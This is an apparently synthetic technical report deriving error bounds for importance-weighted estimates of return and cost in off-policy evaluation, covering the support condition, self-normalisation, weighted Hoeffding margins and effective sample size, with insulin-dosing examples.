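# Error bounds for return and cost estimates from importance-weighted data, and the role of the sum of squared weights

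## What is estimated from logged data, and what the weights do

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well one way of making decisions would perform, using records produced by a different one. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn to act from rewards, and its main tool, importance sampling, comes from statistics. The method is useful when a trial run would be expensive or dangerous. Doctors, for example, cannot try a dosing rule on patients just to learn whether it harms them. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (Li, Bi and Ding, 2026) raises the same difficulty for AI agents, which an auditor would like to judge before they are deployed.

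### The problem

A policy is a rule that gives, for each situation, the probability of each available action. An episode is one complete run of a policy from start to finish. Yeager, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanizing Soundness of Off-Policy Evaluation*, take insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes as their example. There an episode is one day with three decisions, one before each meal. The situation consists of the patient's blood glucose, the target level and the rough size of the meal, and the action is the amount of insulin to inject. After each dose comes a reward, which is lower the further blood glucose strays from its ideal level. The return of the episode is the sum of its rewards. (Many authors shrink later rewards by a discount factor, which changes nothing below.)

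The cost of an episode is a second total, and it records harm. In the insulin case it could be 1 on a day with a severe fall in blood sugar and 0 on any other day. Yeager and colleagues fold this danger into the reward as an extra penalty, and they have reason to make the penalty large, since they report that a single severe episode triples a patient's five-year mortality. Keeping the harm apart as a cost has the advantage that good glucose control on ordinary days cannot make up for too many bad ones. The user names a budget $d$, the largest expected cost that he or she will accept, and the problem becomes

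$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d,$$

where $J_R(\pi)$ and $J_C(\pi)$ are the expected return and expected cost of policy $\pi$. Berducci and Grosu (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, state it in this form. They charge 1 for the step that violates a safety requirement and end the episode there, so that apart from discounting the expected cost is simply the probability of a violation. A budget of 0.25 would then tolerate a violation in one episode out of four.

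From here on, return and cost both lie between 0 and 1. Any bounded total can be put on this scale by subtracting its smallest possible value and dividing by its range, as Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) do in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*. In their advertising simulator, an episode is a run of 20 advertisements and each click earns 1, so dividing the total by 20 is enough. The budget needs the same rescaling as the cost.

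The behaviour policy, $b$, produced the logged data. The target policy, $\pi$, is the one whose return and cost the user wants to know without running it. A plain average of the logged costs estimates $J_C(b)$ rather than the target policy's cost, $J_C(\pi)$.

### Importance weights

Take a single decision first. Suppose the behaviour policy chooses action A with probability 0.8 and action B with probability 0.2, while the target policy would choose each with probability 0.5. A log of 1,000 decisions then holds about 800 As and 200 Bs, where the target policy would have produced about 500 of each. Counting every A as 0.625 of a decision and every B as 2.5 decisions restores the balance. These two numbers are importance weights, and the general formula for context $x$ and action $a$ is

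$$W = \frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{b(a \mid x)}.$$

*Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) applies the same set-up to recommender systems and language models. In a recommender system, the context is a user profile and the action is an item. In a language model, the context is a prompt and the action is a token.

An episode of $T$ decisions needs the ratio of two whole-episode probabilities. Write $\tau$ for the episode, $s_t$ for the situation at step $t$ and $p$ for the chances that belong to the environment, including the chance of each reward. Then

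$$W = \frac{P_\pi(\tau)}{P_b(\tau)} = \frac{p(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, p(s_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_t, a_t)}{p(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T} b(a_t \mid s_t)\, p(s_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_t, a_t)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{b(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

Every factor $p$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. Computing the weight therefore requires only the probabilities that the two policies gave to the logged actions. This makes the method practical, because nobody has an exact model of how a given patient's body responds to insulin. The factors also cancel when part of the situation is hidden from the policy, which is the case that Yeager and colleagues treat.

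The weight is a product of per-step probability ratios, so differences between the policies compound. If the target policy is one and a half times as likely as the behaviour policy to take each logged action, the weight after 20 steps is about 3,300, and if it is half as likely, the weight is about one millionth.

### The ordinary estimator and the support condition

The ordinary estimator multiplies the outcome of each episode by its weight and averages over the $n$ episodes in the log:

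$$\hat{J}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} W_i\, G_i,$$

where $G_i$ is the return of episode $i$, or its cost, depending on which of the two one is estimating. It is unbiased, meaning that its average over all the logs the behaviour policy might have produced equals the true value. For one episode the proof takes two lines, and averaging $n$ episodes leaves the expectation as it was:

$$\mathbb{E}_b[W G] = \sum_{\tau} P_b(\tau)\, \frac{P_\pi(\tau)}{P_b(\tau)}\, G(\tau)$$

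$$= \sum_{\tau} P_\pi(\tau)\, G(\tau) = J(\pi).$$

Yeager and colleagues checked this argument in the proof assistant HOL4. Their version also covers policies that mix discrete and continuous choices, such as a dose that varies randomly up to a fixed maximum. Setting $G = 1$ throughout shows that the weights have expectation 1.

The step from the first line to the second hides a condition. The first sum can only run over episodes that the behaviour policy is able to produce, and the second runs over those that the target policy is able to produce. The two agree for every possible outcome only if $b(a \mid s) = 0$ implies $\pi(a \mid s) = 0$, that is, if the behaviour policy sometimes takes every action that the target policy takes. This is the support condition. When it fails, the ordinary estimator has a bias of

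$$-\sum_{\tau:\, P_b(\tau) = 0} P_\pi(\tau)\, G(\tau),$$

a formula that *RL-PLUS* (2025) derives for whole episodes and Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, for single decisions. In words, the estimator treats everything that the log could never contain as if its outcome were zero.

If the behaviour policy never takes an action that the target policy sometimes takes, the ordinary estimator leaves out that action's contribution and can be too low on average. This is a cautious error for a return, whose worst possible value is zero, and Thomas and colleagues use it to show that their lower bound on return remains valid without the support condition. For a cost, zero is the best possible value, so the same error can make an unsafe policy look safe. Suppose the target policy takes an action C with probability 0.3, and that C costs 0.9 on average while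 everything else costs 0.1. The true expected cost is 0.34, but if the behaviour policy never takes C, the ordinary estimator converges to 0.07, and the policy appears to meet a budget of 0.25. The calculation doesn't reveal the problem because, as Thomas and colleagues point out, an action of probability zero never enters the log, so the division by zero never occurs.

A longer log does not help either. Sachdeva and colleagues give an example with rewards between −1 and 0, which are costs with the sign reversed. A good policy has value −0.1 and a bad one −0.7, but the bad policy puts 0.6 of its probability on actions that never appear in the log. If each of those actions earns −1, the estimate for the bad policy is also −0.1, and a search that maximises the estimate may return the bad policy even with unlimited data. They consider forbidding the unlogged actions, filling in guessed rewards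 for them, and allowing only policies that rarely take them, and they find the last particularly effective. Where the missing probability is known, a cautious user can also fill in the largest possible cost, which in the earlier example gives 0.07 + 0.30 = 0.37, so the policy is correctly rejected. Li and colleagues would instead collect a limited number of new trial runs aimed at the gaps in the log.

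Meeting the condition makes the estimator unbiased, but it does not ensure that a single log gives an accurate estimate. Suppose the behaviour policy now takes C once in 10,000 decisions. About 82% of logs with 2,000 single-decision episodes will not contain C, and their estimates will still be about 0.07. In the remaining logs, C appears with a weight of 3,000 and pushes the estimate to 1.4 or more, even though the cost cannot exceed 1. The estimates average to the correct 0.34 over all logs, but practically none of them is close to it.

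### The self-normalised estimator, and a log of five episodes

Since the weights have expectation 1, a log whose weights average something else has gone astray by a visible amount. The self-normalised estimator corrects for this by dividing by the sum of the weights in place of $n$:

$$\tilde{J}(\pi) = \frac{\sum_i W_i G_i}{\sum_i W_i} = \sum_i w_i\, G_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{W_i}{\sum_j W_j}.$$

*Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) gives this motivation for the self-normalised estimate and describes it as a common default for evaluation. The normalised weights $w_i$ add up to 1, so the estimate is a weighted average of logged outcomes and always lies within their range.

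A made-up log illustrates both estimators. Each episode has two decisions. In the fifth episode, the target policy was twice as likely as the behaviour policy to take each logged action, so the episode's weight is 2 × 2 = 4.

| Episode | Weight $W$ | Return | Cost | $W$ × return | $W$ × cost | Normalised weight $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.050 | 0.071 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.075 | 0.036 |
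| 3 | 2.00 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.60 | 0.400 | 0.286 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.150 | 0.036 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 3.60 | 0.400 | 0.571 |
| Sum | 7.00 | 2.9 | 1.3 | 5.65 | 1.075 | 1.000 |

The ordinary estimate of return is 5.65 / 5 = 1.13, which is again impossible. It is this high because the weights happen to average 1.4. The self-normalised estimate is 5.65 / 7 = 0.81. For cost, the ordinary estimate is 0.215 and the self-normalised estimate is 0.154, compared with a plain average of 0.26 for the behaviour policy.

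With a budget of 0.25, the target policy appears safe on either estimate. But the fifth episode carries 57% of the total weight. If its cost had been 0.5 instead of 0.1, the ordinary estimate would have been 0.535 and the self-normalised one 0.382, both far over the budget. The conclusion depends mostly on one episode, and the effective sample size measures that dependence.

Metelli, Faccio and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling*, note that the self-normalised estimator typically varies less from log to log than the ordinary one but is biased, although the bias shrinks towards zero as the log grows. If the log holds a single episode, the weight cancels and the estimate is that episode's outcome. Its expectation is then the value of the behaviour policy, provided no weight can be zero. If the behaviour policy has the lower expected cost, this estimate of the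 target policy's cost is too low on average. Missing actions also remain a problem. In the example with action C, the self-normalised estimate converges to 0.07 / 0.7 = 0.10, still well below 0.34. *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation* argues for replacing the division with an added correction, which leaves the estimator unbiased.

### What a confidence bound guarantees

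An estimate alone gives no idea of how far off it may be, so the user needs a bound. An upper bound on cost with failure probability $\delta$ is a number $U$, computed from the log by a fixed procedure, for which

$$\Pr\big(J_C(\pi) \le U\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

The probability is over the logs that the behaviour policy could have produced, since the true cost is a fixed number. With $\delta = 0.05$, if the behaviour policy produced a thousand separate logs and the user computed $U$ from each, we would expect at most about 50 of the bounds to fall below the true cost. This does not mean that a particular bound, say 0.23, has a 95% chance of being right. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* distinguishes in this way between a procedure and a single interval it produces, and *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic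 review, cites published studies that presented blurred versions of this distinction as correct.

The guarantee also holds only if all the assumptions behind the calculation are true, as *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* stresses. For logged episodes, these include the assumptions that the episodes are independent, that the behaviour policy's probabilities were recorded correctly, and that the user fixed the target policy before looking at the outcomes. An upper bound on cost also needs the support condition.

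Someone deciding whether to run a new policy wants a lower bound on its return and an upper bound on its cost. Overestimating return can make a poor policy look like an improvement, and underestimating cost can make a dangerous one look safe, so either error can lead them to run a policy they should have rejected. The opposite errors can lead them to reject a good policy, which loses the improvement but keeps the current policy in place.

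The bound on cost matters more than the bound on return. Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *COptiDICE*, observe that a search for good policies can work despite errors in estimated return, as long as better actions still rank above worse ones, whereas the constraint compares the cost estimate itself with a threshold. In their experiments, policies whose estimated cost satisfied the constraint could violate it severely once in use, so they constrained an upper bound on cost instead. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) also compares an upper bound with the cost budget, and *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) identifies underestimated cost as a key factor in violations during training. None of these papers uses whole-episode weights to estimate cost, but underestimating cost causes the same problem whichever method is used.

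In the running example, a user has 2,000 logged episodes from one behaviour policy, with return and cost between 0 and 1. The budget is $d = 0.25$ and the failure probability is $\delta = 0.05$. The user will run a target policy only if the upper bound on its cost is within the budget, the same rule that Berducci and Grosu apply before releasing a policy. The margin is the amount the user adds to the estimated cost to get the upper bound, so a policy with an estimated cost of 0.20 would pass only if the margin were 0.05 or less.

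## Computing the Hoeffding bound when the weights are fixed in advance

The margin is easiest to compute when the user fixes the weights before seeing any outcome. Importance weights generally do not meet this condition, because they depend on the logged actions, which affect the outcomes. This report still covers the fixed-weight case first because its proof is short and shows why uneven weights widen the margin. The proof uses an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963.

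### The inequality and its weighted form

Let $X_1, \dots, X_n$ be independent random variables with sum $S$, and let $r_i$ be the length of the interval in which $X_i$ always lies. Then for every $t > 0$,

$$\Pr\big(S - \mathbb{E}[S] \ge t\big) \le \exp\left(\frac{-2t^2}{r_1^2 + r_2^2 + \dots + r_n^2}\right).$$

Lee and Kim (2026) call this the cornerstone of its field in *A Sharper Hoeffding Bound for Weighted Sums of Exchangeable Random Variables*. The variables may have different distributions, and the user only needs to know their ranges.

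A weighted average fits this form directly. Let $G_i$ be the outcome of episode $i$, with mean $\mu_i$ and a range of length $B$, and let the weights $w_i$ be non-negative constants that add up to 1. The term $w_i G_i$ then has a range of length $w_i B$, so the denominator in the exponent becomes $B^2 \sum_i w_i^2$:

$$\Pr\left(\sum_i w_i \mu_i - \sum_i w_i G_i \ge \varepsilon\right) \le \exp\left(-\frac{2\varepsilon^2}{B^2 \sum_i w_i^2}\right).$$

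This is the direction needed for a cost, and the same bound holds in the other direction for a return. In *Complexity of stochastic branch and bound methods for belief tree search*, Dimitrakakis (2018) derives the weighted form from the inequality for a plain average by the same kind of substitution.

### The proof

In *Concentration Inequalities*, Sutherland (2025) sets out the proof's four steps for sums in general. Each variable $Z_i = w_i(\mu_i - G_i)$ has mean zero and a range of length $w_i B$. The proof bounds the probability that the shortfall of the estimate, $D = \sum_i Z_i$, is at least $\varepsilon$.

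**From a probability to an expectation.** Markov's inequality states that a non-negative variable $Y$ satisfies $\Pr(Y \ge y) \le \mathbb{E}[Y]/y$, since $Y$ contributes at least $y$ to its own average whenever it reaches $y$. Apply this to $\exp(\lambda D)$ for any $\lambda > 0$:

$$\Pr(D \ge \varepsilon) = \Pr\big(\exp(\lambda D) \ge \exp(\lambda\varepsilon)\big) \le \exp(-\lambda \varepsilon)\; \mathbb{E}[\exp(\lambda D)].$$

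Applying Markov's inequality to $D^2$ instead gives Chebyshev's inequality, which is a much weaker bound when the failure probability is small. Sutherland compares the two methods for normally distributed data. At a failure probability of 0.001, Chebyshev's margin is 31.6 standard errors and the exponential method's is 3.9, while the exact margin is 3.3.

**Hoeffding's lemma, for one term.** If $Z$ has mean zero and a range of length $r$, then

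$$\mathbb{E}[\exp(\lambda Z)] \le \exp\left(\frac{\lambda^2 r^2}{8}\right).$$

To prove it, we rescale to a variable $X$ between 0 and 1 with mean $m$, and compare $X$ with a coin flip that equals 1 with probability $m$ and 0 otherwise. Let $f(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}[\exp(\lambda X)]$, and let $g(\lambda) = 1 - m + m\exp(\lambda)$, which is the same expectation for the coin. Both equal 1 at $\lambda = 0$. For $\lambda \ge 0$, the slope of $f$, $\mathbb{E}[X \exp(\lambda X)]$, is at most the slope of $g$, $m\exp(\lambda)$, because $X$ never exceeds 1. So $f$ is at most $g$ for positive $\lambda$, and it is enough to bound $g$.

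The slope of $\ln g$ is

$$q(\lambda) = \frac{m\exp(\lambda)}{1 - m + m\exp(\lambda)},$$

which lies between 0 and 1 and equals $m$ at $\lambda = 0$. Its own slope is $q(1-q)$, which is never more than 1/4. By Taylor's theorem, $\ln g(\lambda) \le m\lambda + \lambda^2/8$, and therefore $\mathbb{E}[\exp(\lambda(X - m))] \le \exp(\lambda^2/8)$. Undoing the rescaling replaces $\lambda$ with $\lambda r$ and gives the lemma.

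**The product over terms.** The outcomes are independent and the weights are constants, so the $Z_i$ are independent too, and the expectation of the product is the product of the expectations:

$$\mathbb{E}[\exp(\lambda D)] = \prod_i \mathbb{E}[\exp(\lambda Z_i)] \le \exp\left(\frac{\lambda^2 B^2 \sum_i w_i^2}{8}\right).$$

The sum of squared weights enters at this point. Each term contributes the square of its range, and the squares add.

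Let $V = B^2 \sum_i w_i^2$. The steps so far give $\Pr(D \ge \varepsilon) \le \exp(-\lambda\varepsilon + \lambda^2 V/8)$ for every positive $\lambda$, so we can choose the $\lambda$ that minimizes the right-hand side. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives $\lambda = 4\varepsilon/V$. The exponent is then $-4\varepsilon^2/V + 2\varepsilon^2/V = -2\varepsilon^2/V$, which completes the proof.

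*Efficient approximation of kernel functions* (Bagchi, 2020) gives another proof of the lemma, which shows where the constant 1/8 comes from. In this proof, the second derivative is the variance of a variable confined to the same interval, and a variable with a range of length $r$ has a variance of at most $r^2/4$. Taylor's theorem halves this to $r^2/8$. An outcome's variance reaches $r^2/4$ only if the outcome is at each end of its range half the time, so the bound is wider than necessary for most real outcomes.

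### The margin

Setting the right-hand side of the weighted inequality equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the margin:

$$m = B\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i w_i^2\, \ln(1/\delta)}{2}}.$$

With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the weighted average of the means is below $\sum_i w_i G_i + m$. Barber (2024), in *Hoeffding and Bernstein inequalities for weighted sums of exchangeable random variables*, writes the margin as $\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)\sum_i w_i^2}$. This is the same formula with $B = 2$, because Barber's outcomes range from −1 to 1.

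When every weight is $1/n$, the sum of squares is also $1/n$, and the margin becomes $B\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$. The margin shrinks at the usual $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate, so halving it takes four times as many episodes. In the running example, $n = 2{,}000$, $B = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, so the margin is $\sqrt{2.996/4{,}000}$, or about 0.027. Because the margin depends on the failure probability $\delta$ only through a logarithm, cutting $\delta$ from 0.05 to 0.001 widens the margin only from 0.027 to 0.042.

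Equal weights give the narrowest margin available. Because the weights add up to 1,

$$\sum_i w_i^2 = \frac{1}{n} + \sum_i \left(w_i - \frac{1}{n}\right)^2,$$

so any departure from equality adds to the sum. Suppose that 20 of the 2,000 episodes hold half the weight between them and the other 1,980 share the rest. Each of the 20 has a weight of 0.025, and together they contribute 20 × 0.025² = 0.0125. The others contribute only 0.00013. The sum of squares is about 0.0126 and the margin about 0.14, five times as wide as before, and roughly what 79 equally weighted episodes would give.

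The table gives the margin for this and other sets of weights on 2,000 episodes. The last column uses a failure probability of 0.025, which a joint bound on return and cost requires.

| Weights | Sum of squared weights | Margin at $\delta = 0.05$ | Margin at $\delta = 0.025$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.0005 | 0.027 | 0.030 |
| 500 episodes hold half | 0.00067 | 0.032 | 0.035 |
| 20 episodes hold half | 0.0126 | 0.138 | 0.153 |
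| One episode holds half | 0.2501 | 0.612 | 0.679 |
| One episode holds everything | 1 | 1.224 | 1.358 |

If one episode has a share $a$ of the weight, the sum of squares cannot fall below $a^2$, however many other episodes the log contains. At $\delta = 0.05$, the margin therefore stays above $1.22a$. When one episode has half the weight, a log of two million episodes gives nearly the same margin as a log of 2,000. Dimitrakakis notes that the sum of squares reaches 1 only when a single weight equals 1. The margin is then wider than the range of the outcome, so the bound rules out no possible value.

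Part of the margin's width comes from allowing for the largest possible variance. Barber also states Bernstein's inequality, which uses the actual standard deviation $\sigma$ of outcomes that all have the same distribution. For outcomes between 0 and 1, its margin is

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)\sum_i w_i^2} + \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{3}\max_i w_i.$$

Suppose 5% of days have a cost of 1 and the rest a cost of 0, so that $\sigma$ is about 0.22. With equal weights, Bernstein's margin is 0.012 and Hoeffding's is 0.027. With 20 episodes holding half the weight, Bernstein's is 0.085 and Hoeffding's is 0.138. But Bernstein's bound requires the user to know $\sigma$, and someone who does not know the average cost rarely knows its standard deviation. Without such extra knowledge, there is less room to improve on Hoeffding's bound. According to *On Hoeffding's inequalities* (Bentkus, 2004), nobody improved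 Hoeffding's bounds for over thirty years, until Michel Talagrand sharpened two of them in 1995 by inserting missing factors.

### What the bound is about

The inequality bounds the gap between the weighted average of the outcomes, $\sum_i w_i G_i$, and the weighted average of the episodes' means, $\sum_i w_i \mu_i$. The proof does not show that this second average is the quantity the user wants to estimate.

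In the running example, one behaviour policy produced all 2,000 episodes, so every $\mu_i$ for cost equals $J_C(b)$, and so does their weighted average under any fixed weights. Weighting such a log with fixed weights therefore cannot provide evidence about a different policy. A user who wants only $J_C(b)$ should weight the episodes equally.

Unequal fixed weights are useful when the means differ and the user wants to average them in different proportions from those in the log. Suppose 1,500 of the logged insulin days come from adults and 500 from children, and a second clinic, which treats as many children as adults, is considering the behaviour policy. The user gives each adult day a weight of 1/3,000 and each child day a weight of 1/1,000, so that each group has half the total weight. The weighted average of the means is then $\tfrac{1}{2}\mu_{\text{adult}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_{\text{child}}$,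 which is the policy's expected cost at the second clinic, provided its adults and children resemble those in the log. The reweighting widens the margin only from 0.027 to 0.032 (second row of the table).

The bound still holds even though these weights depend on the patients' ages, which were not fixed in advance. Age is a covariate, a fact about the episode recorded before any decision. For any given list of ages, the weights are constants and the outcomes are still independent, so the bound fails with probability at most $\delta$. Since this is true for every list, the failure probability averaged over all lists is also at most $\delta$.

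Finer covariates add a second source of error. If the user weights each day by its starting blood glucose to match the second clinic's patients, $\sum_i w_i\mu_i$ is an average over the glucose readings in the log. It only approximates the average over the clinic's patients, and the margin does not cover the difference.

Voting rules are a case in which people really do set the weights by design. In a weighted voting system, a constitution or treaty gives each member a number of votes before anyone votes. *Effectiveness, Decisiveness and Success in Weighted Voting Systems* (2017) applies Hoeffding's inequality to members who each vote yes independently with probability $p$. The chance that the weighted share of yes votes differs from $p$ by $\alpha$ or more, in either direction, is at most

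$$2\exp\left(-2\alpha^2\, \frac{(\sum_i w_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}\right).$$

The weights here need not add up to 1, so the bound depends on the sum of their squares divided by the square of their sum. If one member keeps a fixed share of the votes, that ratio does not shrink to zero as more members join, as with the dominant episode.

### When the assumptions hold

The proof requires independent outcomes, a known range, and weights chosen without looking at the outcomes. A safety test on fresh data can meet the first and third conditions almost automatically. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) train a language model to be helpful subject to a limit on harmful answers, then test it on prompts kept out of training. A separate cost model scores the harm in each answer. Chittepu and colleagues argue that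 the scores are independent because the prompts are independent and the cost model scores each answer separately. The weights are fixed in advance because every prompt counts equally.

The range condition is harder to meet in their case because their cost scores have no natural limits, and they try safety thresholds from 0 down to −12. They mention the equal-weight Hoeffding bound as an option but use Student's t-test, which needs no range and instead assumes that the average score follows a normal distribution. This assumption is a reasonable approximation for large samples, but it doesn't give an exact guarantee. In one experiment they reserve 4,000 prompts for the test. If the scores could span 20 units, the Hoeffding margin at $\delta = 0.05$ would be 0.39 units, compared with 0.019 for a cost between 0 and 1.

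The range must cover every value that could occur, not just those in the log. Suppose one episode in 5,000 causes a harm of size 500 and every other cost is below 1. This rare harm adds 0.1 to the expected cost, but about two thirds of logs with 2,000 episodes contain no instance of it. A user who took $B = 1$ from such a log would compute a margin of 0.027 and miss an error nearly four times as large.

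Independence fails when several episodes share a cause. If the 2,000 insulin days come from 200 patients with ten days each, a patient who responds badly to the doses may have ten bad days. A safe remedy is to average each patient's days and treat the patient as the unit. If the patients are independent, the bound applies with $n = 200$, and the margin rises to 0.087.

Independence is unnecessary in one common situation, when someone such as an auditor draws records at random from a finite archive without replacement. The draws are dependent, but they are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Barber proves that the fixed-weight bound still holds for exchangeable outcomes if no weight is negative, with the average of the whole archive in place of the expected value.

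The bound can fail when some weights are negative, as they are when the auditor subtracts one group's average from another's. Barber's example is an archive of two records with values 1 and −1. Drawing both and subtracting always gives 2 or −2, and the variance is twice that of two independent draws. The correction is small for a large archive. With 2,000 records, Barber's version of the bound increases the squared margin by about 0.4%, and Lee and Kim's increases it by less than 0.1%. Lee and Kim also prove that any bound covering all weights must include some increase of order $1/N$, where $N$ is the size of the archive.

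Exchangeability does not protect against an error common to the whole archive. If a faulty sensor lowers every recorded cost by 0.1, the average of the drawn records will still be close to the archive's average, which is 0.1 too low.

The condition on the weights is the easiest to break by accident, since deleting an episode amounts to giving it a weight of zero. For example, suppose a policy has a true expected cost of 0.30, and 600 of the 2,000 episodes in the log have cost 1 while the rest have cost 0. The user reviews the costly episodes and removes 250 that they judge to be faulty records. The estimate is now 350/1,750 = 0.20 and the margin is 0.029, so the upper bound of 0.229 is within the budget of 0.25. But the proof no longer applies, because when a weight depends on the outcome it multiplies, the mean of $w_i G_i$ is no longer $w_i\mu_i$, and $Z_i$ does not have mean zero. The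 bound would have remained valid if the user had removed records by a rule that did not depend on the outcomes, such as whether a sensor failed a check before the day began.

### Bounding return and cost together

A user who wants a lower bound on return and an upper bound on cost has two chances of being wrong. Giving each bound a failure probability of $\delta/2$ keeps the total within $\delta$, because the probability that at least one of two events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. This is the union bound. With the return $R_i$ and the cost $C_i$ of each episode both between 0 and 1, the two statements

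$$\sum_i w_i\, \mathbb{E}[R_i] \ge \sum_i w_i R_i - m', \qquad \sum_i w_i\, \mathbb{E}[C_i] \le \sum_i w_i C_i + m', \qquad m' = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i w_i^2\,\ln(2/\delta)}{2}},$$

hold together with probability at least $1 - \delta$. The union bound requires nothing of the relation between return and cost. This matters because both come from the same episodes, and a day that goes badly is likely to have a low return as well as a high cost.

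In the running example with equal weights, the joint margin is 0.030, compared with 0.027 for one bound alone. When 20 episodes have half the weight, the margins are 0.153 and 0.138.

The two shares of the failure probability need not be equal. A user who worries more about cost could assign 0.04 to cost and 0.01 to return, which with equal weights gives margins of 0.028 for cost and 0.034 for return. The user must choose the split before looking at the data, for the same reason that the weights must be fixed in advance.

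Requiring more bounds to hold together widens each margin only slightly. Bagchi applies the union bound to every pair of points in a data set, and the amount of sampling needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of points. A clinic that tracked ten kinds of harm alongside the return would need eleven bounds, each with a margin of 0.037 if the weights were equal.

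## Measuring how far the weights reduce the effective sample size

For fixed weights, the Hoeffding margin depends on the weights only through the sum of their squares. The reciprocal of that sum, called the effective sample size, is easier to interpret because it is a number of episodes. It was about 79 in the earlier log, where 20 of 2,000 episodes held half the weight. Researchers also compute it for importance weights, but the reasoning behind it is much weaker there.

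### The observed effective sample size

The observed effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{\left(\sum_i W_i\right)^2}{\sum_i W_i^2}.$$

It comes from the variance of a weighted average. Suppose that the outcomes are independent with a common variance $\sigma^2$ and that the weights are constants. Multiplying an outcome by $w_i$ multiplies its variance by $w_i^2$, so

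$$\text{Var}\left(\sum_i w_i G_i\right) = \sigma^2 \sum_i w_i^2.$$

A plain average of $k$ outcomes has variance $\sigma^2/k$. This equals the variance of the weighted average when $k = 1/\sum_i w_i^2$, so the weighted average is as precise as a plain average of that many outcomes.

If four weights are each 0.25, their squares sum to 0.25 and the effective sample size is 1/0.25 = 4. If the weights are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, their squares sum to 0.52 and the effective sample size is 1/0.52, or about 1.9. For the five-episode log from earlier, with raw weights of 0.5, 0.25, 2, 0.25 and 4, it is $7^2/20.375$, or about 2.4.

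The same number can be written in terms of the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. The normalised weights have mean $1/n$, so

$$\text{CV}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (n w_i - 1)^2 = n\sum_i w_i^2 - 1, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad n_{\text{obs}} = \frac{n}{1 + \text{CV}^2}.$$

For the weights 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the squared coefficient of variation is 1.08, and 4/2.08 is again 1.9.

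In *Reconstructing and resampling*, a guide for gravitational-wave astronomers, Ashton (2026) traces the measure to Leslie Kish, who introduced it in 1965 to describe how much precision a survey loses when its weights are unequal. Ashton cites a 1992 technical report by Augustine Kong for the measure's derivation in importance sampling. In *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) found that Kong's report leaves out the last step needed to reach the formula. They found that step only in a 2010 blog post by one of the three, although they estimate that thousands of publications use the result.

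### The second moment of the weights

The observed value belongs to one log, and another log from the same behaviour policy would give a different value. The corresponding property of the two policies is the second moment of the weights,

$$d_2 = \mathbb{E}_b[W^2] = 1 + \text{Var}_b(W),$$

where the second equality holds because the weights have expectation 1. The population effective sample size is $n/d_2$. To see the connection, write the observed value as $n$ times the squared average of the $W_i$, divided by the average of the $W_i^2$. In a long enough log the first average approaches 1 and the second approaches $d_2$, provided $d_2$ is finite.

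In the earlier example, the behaviour policy chose actions A and B with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the target policy chose each half the time. The weights were 0.625 and 2.5, so $d_2 = 0.8 \times 0.625^2 + 0.2 \times 2.5^2 = 1.56$. A log of 2,000 decisions therefore has a population effective sample size of 1,280.

The second moment can grow very quickly as the policies move apart. Suppose that both policies draw a dose from a normal distribution with variance 1, and that the target policy's mean is higher by $m$. If $x$ is the distance of a dose from the behaviour policy's mean, its weight is

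$$W = \frac{\exp(-(x-m)^2/2)}{\exp(-x^2/2)} = \exp\left(mx - \frac{m^2}{2}\right).$$

For a standard normal variable, the expectation of $\exp(sx)$ is $\exp(s^2/2)$. Setting $s = 2m$ gives

$$d_2 = \exp(-m^2)\;\mathbb{E}_b[\exp(2mx)] = \exp(-m^2)\exp(2m^2) = \exp(m^2).$$

Shifts of 1, 2 and 3 standard deviations therefore reduce the effective sample size by factors of about 2.7, 55 and 8,100. Ashton derives the same rate for any weights whose logarithms are normally distributed and confirms it in a simulation with shifted normals.

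Most of this second moment comes from doses near $x = 2m$. For $m = 3$, that is six standard deviations above the behaviour policy's mean, a level exceeded about once in a billion draws. A log of 2,000 doses will almost never contain a dose that high, so its observed effective sample size will be far too high.

### Growth with the length of the episode

The weight of an episode is the product of its per-step ratios, $\rho_t = \pi(a_t \mid s_t)/b(a_t \mid s_t)$. Suppose that, whatever has happened so far, the next ratio has an expected square of $c$. Then the last step contributes a factor of $c$ to $\mathbb{E}_b[W^2]$ whatever came before it, the step before that contributes another, and so on back to the start. An episode of $T$ steps has

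$$d_2 = c^{\,T}.$$

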